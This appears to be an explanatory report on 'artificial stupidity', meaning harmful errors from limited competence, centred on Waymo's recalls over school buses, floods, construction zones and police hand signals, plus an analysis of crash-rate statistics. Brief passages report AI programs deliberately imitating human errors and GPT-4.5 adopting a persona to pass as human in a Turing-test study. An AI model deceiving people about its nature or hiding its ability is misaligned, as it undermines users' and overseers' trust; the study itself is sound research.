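# Artificial stupidity: failures of limited competence in driverless cars, care robots and medical diagnosis

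## What artificial stupidity means

Artificial stupidity is harmful error by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that lacks the competence its task demands. Examples would be a driverless car that fails to recognise a cyclist and hits him, or a diagnostic program that mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue. Artificial stupidity is usually contrasted with superintelligence, the idea of a machine so much more capable than people that it could escape their control. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, used the phrase in a television interview for the BBC programme HARDtalk in October 2017.

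The background to the interview was a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he reasoned that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Prof Winfield* (2017), a short summary of the interview, reports that Winfield thought this "an extraordinarily unlikely event" and said artificial stupidity was the bigger danger. His own concerns included jobs, the weaponisation of AI, and standards for driverless cars, care robots and medical diagnosis AI.

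Winfield had worked on safety-critical systems in industry before he became an academic. Two weeks before the broadcast, he told a House of Lords inquiry that AIs are "just engineered systems like washing machines and word processors" (Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2017). He wanted makers of AI to have to show that it is safe, as makers of washing machines do. In his view, driverless cars and diagnostic programs should meet the standards of provable safety and reliability that people expect of aircraft autopilots and medical equipment. He agreed with the chairman that AI could never be totally risk free.

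### Two senses of the phrase

Both the phrase and the argument Winfield used it to make are older than the interview. Liebowitz (1989) asked in the subtitle of *If there is artificial intelligence* whether there is such a thing as artificial stupidity. The phrase's use as a reply to Hawking goes back at least to Mark Bishop's New Scientist article *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (2014), which gave the example of poorly designed autonomous weapons that, set against each other, could very quickly turn a tense situation into a catastrophe. Quentin Hardy made a similar contrast in a TimesLIVE newspaper column, *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015), and Bundy (2016) argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* that the threat comes from machines that are "too dumb".

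Computer scientists also use the phrase in a different sense, to mean deliberately handicapping a program. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) call an AI artificially stupid on a task when its designers limit it to match human ability. The idea comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed that a machine might show intelligence by passing for a person in a typed conversation. One objection was that an interrogator could identify the machine by how accurately it did arithmetic. Turing replied that the machine would make mistakes on purpose.

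The first Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on Turing's test, went in 1991 to a program that misled its judges partly by imitating typing errors. "Artificial stupidity" became a term in the controversy that followed, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. The typing errors may not have won the program the prize. Shieber (1994), a referee at the event, credited the win in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* to the programmer's choice of topic, "whimsical conversation", which meant that a nonsensical reply counted as playing the part. Five of the ten judges took the program for a human. Three judges took a woman who was a Shakespeare enthusiast for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

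Even much stronger programs pass as human more often when they are given a persona. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges talk for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then pick the human. The judges picked OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to write as an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. Judges who based their verdict on a participant's lack of knowledge tended to be right, so a modern model has to appear ignorant of things that most people do not know. Game designers also handicap their programs, because players don't enjoy an opponent with perfect aim. Game Developer's *Intelligent Mistakes* recommends that the computer "throw the game" to keep it fun. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose handicapping a future general AI for safety, by capping its memory and computing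 power so that it stays weak.

Designers can improve a deliberately handicapped program by removing the handicap, but a driverless car that fails to detect a cyclist is already performing as well as it can. Its makers may not know that this is inadequate until it hits someone. Both meanings of artificial stupidity are used even in games, where Game AI Pro warns developers against it in the sense of an action that looks obviously wrong. The rest of this report uses the phrase only in Winfield's sense, for stupidity that is unintended and harmful.

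### The basic terms

The problem that worried Winfield is usually *limited competence*, meaning that a machine performs well on some cases of a task but fails on others that a capable person would handle. A care robot has limited competence if it lifts a cup from a clear table a hundred times but then closes its gripper on a hand resting beside the cup. A machine that failed at everything would be less dangerous because nobody would use it.

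*Reliability* is the probability that a system does its task correctly over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. If a care robot completes 990 of 1,000 trial transfers from bed to chair on dry, level floors, its estimated reliability on such floors is 99% per transfer. The trial does not measure its reliability on a wet bathroom floor.

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, users) in which its makers intend it to work, for example the mapped streets of one city, below 60 kilometres an hour, without snow. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which developers trained a model and the cases it meets in use, as when a diagnostic model trained on images from one maker's scanners receives images from another's. The makers decide the design domain and can write it down, whereas a shift can happen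 without anyone's decision or knowledge. A car may be inside its design domain, on a mapped street in dry weather, and still meet a type of electric scooter that did not exist when its developers collected their data.

A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm. A care robot whose software has frozen while it grips a patient's arm is in a hazardous state, even if a nurse frees the patient before any injury. Safety engineers count hazards as well as injuries because injuries may be rare, and a record without any may only mean that someone nearby intervened in time.

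*Assurance* is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, such as the track tests, simulations and design reviews a manufacturer carries out before its car takes passengers at night. This work produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use in a stated setting. A hospital might accept a safety case for a model that checks mammograms after a radiologist has read them. The same safety case would not justify using the model without a radiologist, because there would be no radiologist to catch the cancers the model misses.

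### Why a high average can hide dangerous errors

Suppose that a system is right 99.9% of the time and that people use it a million times a day. The expected number of errors is the number of uses multiplied by the chance of error in each:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 errors a day, or 365,000 a year.

To bring this down to one error a day, the system would have to be right 99.9999% of the time. An individual user is also likely to meet an error sooner than they might expect from a 99.9% success rate. Someone who calls on a home robot ten times a day makes 1,000 requests in 100 days. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 requests go well is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one error in that time.

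A system that makes a thousand errors a day may still be acceptable, since most of the errors may be harmless and people doing the same work might make 3,000. But the average doesn't show which errors the system makes or whom they affect.

A fleet of driverless cars that makes a million manoeuvres a day and gets 99.9% of them right makes 1,000 errors. If 10,000 of those manoeuvres happen at night in heavy rain and all the errors fall among them, the cars are wrong one time in ten on wet nights and never wrong in ordinary conditions. Errors of this kind also tend to repeat, because every car in the fleet runs the same software and will make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas bad habits vary from one human driver to another.

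If one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, a program that declares every patient healthy is right 99.9% of the time. It has no medical value, because it misses everyone who is ill. The relevant measure is sensitivity, the share of ill patients the program identifies, which in this case is zero.

A test score also applies only to the kinds of case that were in the test. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Falk discusses GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program that won a leading contest in 2014 by scoring 93.33% on pictures it had never seen. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. GoogLeNet sorts every picture into one of 1,000 categories and cannot recognise that a picture belongs in none of them. Researchers have fooled networks of this type into giving confident, absurd answers by rotating an object or pasting one image into another.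 Falk, borrowing a distinction from Kant, calls this stupidity of judgement, because the program has plenty of concepts but misapplies them. Stupidity of understanding would be a lack of concepts. Whether or not a network really has concepts, its confidence in an answer may be no guide to whether it can handle the case.

### Why learned software is harder to certify than an autopilot

Aircraft autopilots and train brakes also have to avoid rare and terrible failures, and engineers have demanding techniques for proving that they do. In his Robohub essay *The infrastructure of life part 1* (January 2017), Winfield asked why nobody was applying those techniques to diagnostic AIs, assistive robots or, he was willing to bet, driverless cars. He attributed this partly to how fast the field was moving, but mostly to the old methods being incompatible with the new systems.

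Learning is incompatible with safety assurance as engineers practise it, which assumes that a system will never change after they certify it. This is a very good reason why autopilots do not learn. A system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so its certificate stops being accurate once the system learns something new after the assessment.

Winfield's other difficulty concerns artificial neural networks, the technique behind most of the recent progress. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Winfield wrote that no one can find out why a trained network makes a particular decision by examining its internal structure. An investigator can trace an autopilot's wrong command to a line of code and the written requirement behind it, but a network has no such line for its decisions.

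He called the problem of certifying learning systems "hard but not intractable", and thought that developers could avoid the opacity by using other kinds of AI. This would slow development and probably require regulation, such as a law against running a driverless car without a certified autopilot. The standards for certifying one did not exist when he wrote. He went further before the Lords committee, saying that nobody should use opaque systems such as deep learning where a failure could cause serious harm.

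The first half of this account no longer holds for most deployed models, which do not learn while they work. The developer trains the network, freezes its weights and distributes it, and every copy runs on the same weights until the developer issues an update. Exceptions have existed for years. The BBC's report on Hawking mentioned a predictive keyboard that learned which words he was likely to want, and Cleverbot, a chatbot that learns from its past conversations. But a certificate can apply to a particular version of a frozen model, much as it does for an autopilot. Winfield's objection applies again at each update, because the same weights serve many different cases. Retraining a car's network to recognise scooters may alter how it responds to pushchairs, so the evidence collected for the old version does not automatically carry over to the new one. The streets or hospital where a model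 operates can also change, and this distribution shift can make last year's evidence out of date even if the weights stay the same.

His second point has held up better, though "impossible" was too strong. Researchers can partly examine a trained network. Falk describes how some of GoogLeNet's internal filters respond to edges and others, deeper in, to an eye or a dog's nose, and how a technique called Deep Dream alters a picture to exaggerate whatever features the network has detected. Researchers can learn from this what the network responds to, but they learn much less than an autopilot's engineers know about their system, because nobody wrote down a rule for what counts as a cyclist. The developers supplied examples, and the training produced a rule that no one can fully read. They can test it on as many cyclists as they can find, but the test only measures the percentage it recognizes.

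## How driverless cars misjudge the road

A driverless car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving within an operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed for. The best-documented failures come from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis. Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

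Much of the record exists because American recall law requires a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that this applies even if the company has already repaired every vehicle. For driverless taxis, the result is usually a software recall, in which the company formally declares the defect and corrects it by sending out new software. The cars need not go back to a garage, and most stay in service.

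These filings are short and give the company's own account of the cause, but they are still the best evidence outsiders have about which part of a system failed. The cars involved can handle most situations, and Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do.

### From the sensors to the brakes

An automated driving system repeats a cycle many times a second. Engineers usually divide the cycle into steps, although in recent systems a single neural network may perform several of them.

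| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser and radar echoes, satellite signals | Images, measured distances and speeds, the car's position on a map |
| Recognition | The sensor data and the map | A list of objects, each with a type, position and speed |
| Prediction | That list, with its history over the last few seconds | Several possible movements for each road user, each with a probability |
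| Path choice | The predicted movements, the map, the traffic rules and the destination | A path and a speed for the next few seconds, which become steering and braking |
| Fallback | Signs that another step has failed or found no acceptable answer | A request for human advice, or a command to pull over or stop |

The sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. Cameras pick up colour and writing, such as a red light or a road sign. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar measures how fast an object is approaching, even in fog. The car also relies on a detailed map the company prepared in advance, so it can follow a lane whose paint has worn away. A road crew can make this map out of date in a few minutes by putting out cones.

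Recognition turns millions of measurements into a short list of objects. One entry might be a school bus, 12 metres ahead, stationary, with its red lights flashing. The car does not respond to an object missing from the list, and it responds wrongly to one with the wrong label.

Nobody can know what another road user will do, so the prediction software works with probabilities. It might give a stopped bus an 80% chance of staying put for the next few seconds and a 20% chance of pulling away. The planning software then compares many candidate paths and scores each for danger, illegality, obstruction of others and delay. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, describes this as constantly ranking hazards such as vehicles, debris and lane markings to decide which the car should respond to first. A car can therefore detect everything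 around it correctly and still do the wrong thing if its software ranks one danger too far above another.

The fallback covers whatever the other steps cannot handle. The car may ask for remote assistance, which is advice or information from a person elsewhere. It may also pull over or stop where it is.

### Chains, gates and a towed pickup

Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers in at least seven low-speed crashes. Nobody was hurt. NBC Washington attributes the crashes to software that sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects. A chain across a driveway fills few pixels in an image and reflects few laser pulses, so software can easily discard it as noise. Waymo had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement when NHTSA began asking about them in May 2024. The company had installed a fix in all 1,212 affected cars by late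 December and issued a recall the following spring.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck after wrongly predicting how it would move. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup's front end sticking out into a turn lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo came up behind it and hit the same pickup, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024). Cuthbertson (2024), in *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall*, reports that Waymo called the scenario rare and said the tow truck driver had hitched the pickup improperly.

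Both points may be fair, but a human driver who sees a vehicle on a tow hook knows it will go wherever the tow truck goes. The second Waymo ran the same software as the first, so it made the same mistake.

A collision does not always show that a driverless car made a mistake. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A child who appears that suddenly may leave any driver too little time to stop. But that does not settle whether the car should have been going more slowly, since it was drop-off time and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

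### Why the cars drove past school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. When the lights flash and the arm is out, other drivers must stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the full length of its other side. It passed the extended crossing arm while children were getting off nearby, and then the extended stop arm.

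The car had clearly detected the bus, since it steered carefully around it. Waymo explained the behaviour that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had been in place for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

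A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the planning software assigns a penalty of 10 points for blocking a bus that is about to move and 6 points for passing a bus with its stop arm out. If the prediction software puts the chance that the bus is about to move at 20%, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for waiting and 6 points for passing, so the car waits. An update to the prediction software then raises the estimate for the same scene to 80%, while the planning software and its rule about school buses stay the same. The expected penalty for waiting is now 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, so the car passes the bus.

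Waymo changed the software's ranking so that it no longer puts getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. In the invented example, this would mean raising the penalty for passing the bus so high that no prediction could outweigh it.

The defect took about two months to find and remove:

- Waymo deployed the August release broadly in mid-September.
- On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's monitoring caught this, and Waymo later identified it as the first known case.
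- In October the company's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, and traced the cause.
- On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule. It reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the period. The response was quick for a software company, but it came after events on public roads, because whatever testing Waymo did before the release had not revealed the problem. An update to one part of the system had changed how another, apparently sound part behaved.

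The August release may not explain every case. Atlanta's school district reported that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses six times between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any incidents before the release must have had another cause. NHTSA thought from the start that there had probably been earlier incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

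### Floods, roadworks and an officer's raised hand

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood, in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as one where, on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

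The car had at least partly recognised the hazard, but it responded wrongly. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle or a patch of rough tarmac, but in deep water it only means that the car enters the flood at a lower speed. A person who cannot tell how deep the water is will usually stop, because driving into deep water is much worse than stopping unnecessarily for shallow water.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Waymo reported the incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. The roadworks were planned in advance, so in principle Waymo could have put them on its maps.

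On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognised the roadworks, or both. The first failure requires a change in how the software ranks dangers, and the second requires better recognition of closures. Waymo did not name the other dangers or say how many cars had failed in each way, and its repair addressed both failures.

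Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo to San Francisco that month when it drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. "There were lights going on. Police in the distance, and it sped up," he told CBS News in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. One frightened passenger's recollection is weak evidence about speed, but Waymo confirmed in a filing that its cars could "drive at speed" in such zones, and its repair included making them slow down when they detect that they may be in one.

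On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction when one of them signalled a Waymo to stop. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the car recognised the signal and stopped completely before the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo concluded that the system did not properly retain an officer's command while the officer was out of sight.

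A learner driver would have kept waiting, because a command to stop lasts until the officer changes it, even if a lorry passes in between. The car could read a hand signal, which is a hard problem, but it failed to keep waiting, which most people would not think of as a skill. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the company began sending out a repair in mid-September, four months after the crash, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it finished on 6 November.

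### What happened after the repairs

In December 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that updates meant to fix how its cars behaved around school buses had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). By then there was evidence of a continuing problem in Austin, Texas. The city's school district had listed 19 times since the start of the school year that Waymo cars had passed school buses, including once while a student who had just walked in front of the car was still in the road. It had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November the regulator emailed Waymo to ask whether it had agreed to this request and whether it had a software fix (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*,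 2025).

According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the district said the cars had passed its buses at least five times after the update that was supposed to fix the problem. By late January 2026 the district's total had reached 23, and Education Week (2026) quoted its spokesperson as saying that the violations had continued after the December recall. Cameras on the buses recorded the cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. Its page on the case lists incidents on 12 and 14 January, the second of which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

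In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to investigate whether an earlier recall had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

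Both statements can be true, and neither establishes whether the repair worked. By Waymo's account, the defect was on the road for about two months, while NHTSA opened its query nearly a year after the repair. Most of the incidents could fall in the longer period even if the rate had dropped considerably. The fleet was also growing, so more cars were encountering school buses. The later incidents do show that the repair did not end the behaviour and that the August release is unlikely to have been its only cause.

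Waymo's measure is also imperfect, because a car is cited only if a camera or police officer records it and someone pursues the matter. Waymo's first known case, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. Part of the period since March was also summer holiday, when few school buses run. Eight months without a citation is still encouraging if the cars met as many buses in term time as before. A count of all the stopped school buses the cars met, and of how many they passed, would be a far better measure.

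The freeway repair was less successful. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June 2026, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and added freeway rides in Austin in September. Between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong, eight of its cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, holding back traffic so that crews can clear debris or a crash further on. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one in California, but despite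 his confusion he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. Limited competence leaves out the kind of inference he made, which was that an officer swerving ahead of him with the car's lights on did not want him to overtake. He could work this out without a rule for traffic breaks.

Waymo reacted on 6 November by narrowing the conditions in which its cars could operate, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more cars drove into a coned-off construction area on 9 November, and the company added restrictions over the next two days. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from running cars without a driver on California freeways. The department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo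 robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It noted that the November incidents came after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The order stands until Waymo shows that it has dealt with the deficiencies.

Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November it filed two further recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for the officer's hand signal, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The hand signal repair was already in place. Waymo had no final remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recall, and its interim remedy was to stay off freeways. It reported no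 collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents of October and November, but a car moving at speed among road workers is still a hazard.

Waymo had used the same kind of stopgap for floods. Its interim remedy in April changed the maps and added weather restrictions to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, but it did not change what a car does when it meets deep water. On 11 May, NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to file an amended report describing the actual remedy (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). That month, CBS News reports, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets.

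Shrinking the operational design domain is a reasonable measure while engineers work on a fix, and it is fast. Waymo had applied the flood restrictions to every car on the day of the accident. But the measure depends on the company knowing in advance where the hazard will be. A forecast can miss a cloudburst, and a road crew may close a lane earlier than planned. Waymo eventually excluded freeways altogether, a restriction that works without knowing where the roadworks are.

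### When stopping is the danger

A driverless car cannot always avoid harm by stopping. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian, and a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then struck her and dragged her along the road. According to the recall Cruise filed the following month, its car stopped after the impact, but the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over out of the way of traffic, its normal response to a minor crash, while the woman was still underneath it.

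Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible and required by law, but it was disastrous here because the system had misjudged what had just happened. A person who had felt the impact and seen someone fall in front of the bonnet would have stayed where they were and got out to look. The recall changed the software so that the car would stay still after a collision of this type.

The case also shows that a company's own account can leave out important facts. CNN reports that state and federal agencies found Cruise had not been forthcoming, and in particular had not made clear that its car dragged the woman after hitting her. California took away Cruise's permits to run the cars. No agency has made such a finding about Waymo's filings, but they also come from an interested party. The school bus videos from Austin were useful because Waymo did not control them.

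A fallback that is harmless for one car can cause trouble when hundreds of cars use it at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

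The arithmetic of such a queue is unforgiving. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 taxis, that each asks for help once every five hours, and that a request takes a remote worker one minute. This makes 200 requests an hour, or 200 minutes of work, which keeps between three and four people busy. A cautious company might have 20 on duty. Now the power fails, and every taxi comes to a dark junction every five minutes and asks about each one:

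1,000 × 12 = 12,000 requests an hour, or 12,000 minutes of work.

The company would need 200 people to keep up. With 20, only one request in ten would be answered in the hour it was made, and the other cars would wait at junctions. The queue would eventually stop growing because stopped cars send no new requests, but by then most of the fleet would be standing still.

The staffing had looked generous on the assumption that cars get into difficulty independently, which is roughly true on an ordinary day. A power cut, flood or earthquake affects every car in the area at once, when fire engines and ambulances most need the road. City officials were already complaining before 2024 that driverless cars blocked emergency vehicles. Testing one car at a dark junction would not have revealed any of this, because the car would have sent its query, received an answer within seconds and driven on.

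A company can reduce the danger by hiring more remote workers, sending cars home when the power fails, or letting them cross dark junctions without asking a remote worker. Letting cars cross without asking removes the queue, but it also removes a check by a human who might notice something the car missed. Remote workers can also make mistakes, and one once gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus.

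## Crash records and the miles needed to prove safety

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo's safety data page, they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Cars in this fleet also passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes.

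### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is engaged. Waymo uses these reports to count its own crashes, regardless of fault. For comparison, its researchers estimate human crash rates from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, giving more weight to the areas where it drives most.

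| Outcome | What counts | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | Police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag | An airbag opened in any vehicle involved | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | Someone reported an injury, however slight | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

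A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a result. Waymo plots its own intervals on charts. The intervals in the table are approximations calculated from Waymo's crash counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human crash rate is known exactly.

The serious-injury figure is based on the fewest crashes. Waymo's cars had three, where human drivers would have had about 58, and a fourth would have lowered the reduction from 95% to 93%. The any-injury figure is based on about 183 crashes, compared with an expected 1,024, so its interval is narrower.

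The proportional reduction in injury crashes is greatest for those involving a single vehicle, of which Waymo's cars had two and human drivers would have had 72. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell almost as much (15 against 404) and account for the largest number of crashes avoided. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%. The reduction is smallest when one vehicle runs into the back of another (88 injury crashes against 169), presumably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

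Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

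The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

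Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%), almost the same as the company's own figure, although the IIHS used a different method.

In San Francisco the rate was only 35% lower, and in Austin it was 3% higher, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. There were three bicycle crashes, too few to judge, and the interval ran from 62% fewer than human drivers to more than three times as many. Waymo's later and larger count includes nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

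### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) raises this objection. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that sober drivers' crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are fair, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a taxi wants to know how it compares with careful drivers. In a rough calculation that removes a third of human injury crashes and keeps the miles the same, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.51 per million miles, and Waymo's is still lower, by 73%.

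Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, and raises the human crash rate by nearly half to compensate. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that it may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human rate is 2.56 and Waymo's is 74% lower. If we also exclude a third of the human crashes, Waymo's rate is still 61% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so any under-reporting there makes human drivers look better than they are.

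Waymo's cars and human drivers also use different roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures, and its weighting by location accounts for much of the difference between busy and quiet districts. The weighting can't account for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo probably drives more on slow streets, where a collision does less harm. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for people. These are shares of crashes, not of miles, so they can't show how much easier or harder Waymo's driving was. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only city roads mapped in advance. The record provides no evidence about driving on country lanes or in snow.

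In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car, which has no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much this matters across all operators of driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in that comparison and in 66% of the crashes with human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with people inside, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo's reply is that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good answer because empty cars can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes, though they may exaggerate the reduction in injuries.

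Waymo's staff wrote the main papers, and every study of Waymo's crash rate, including the one by the IIHS, depends on mileage that the company supplies. Anyone can download the data and check the arithmetic against the federal crash reports, although companies also write those reports.

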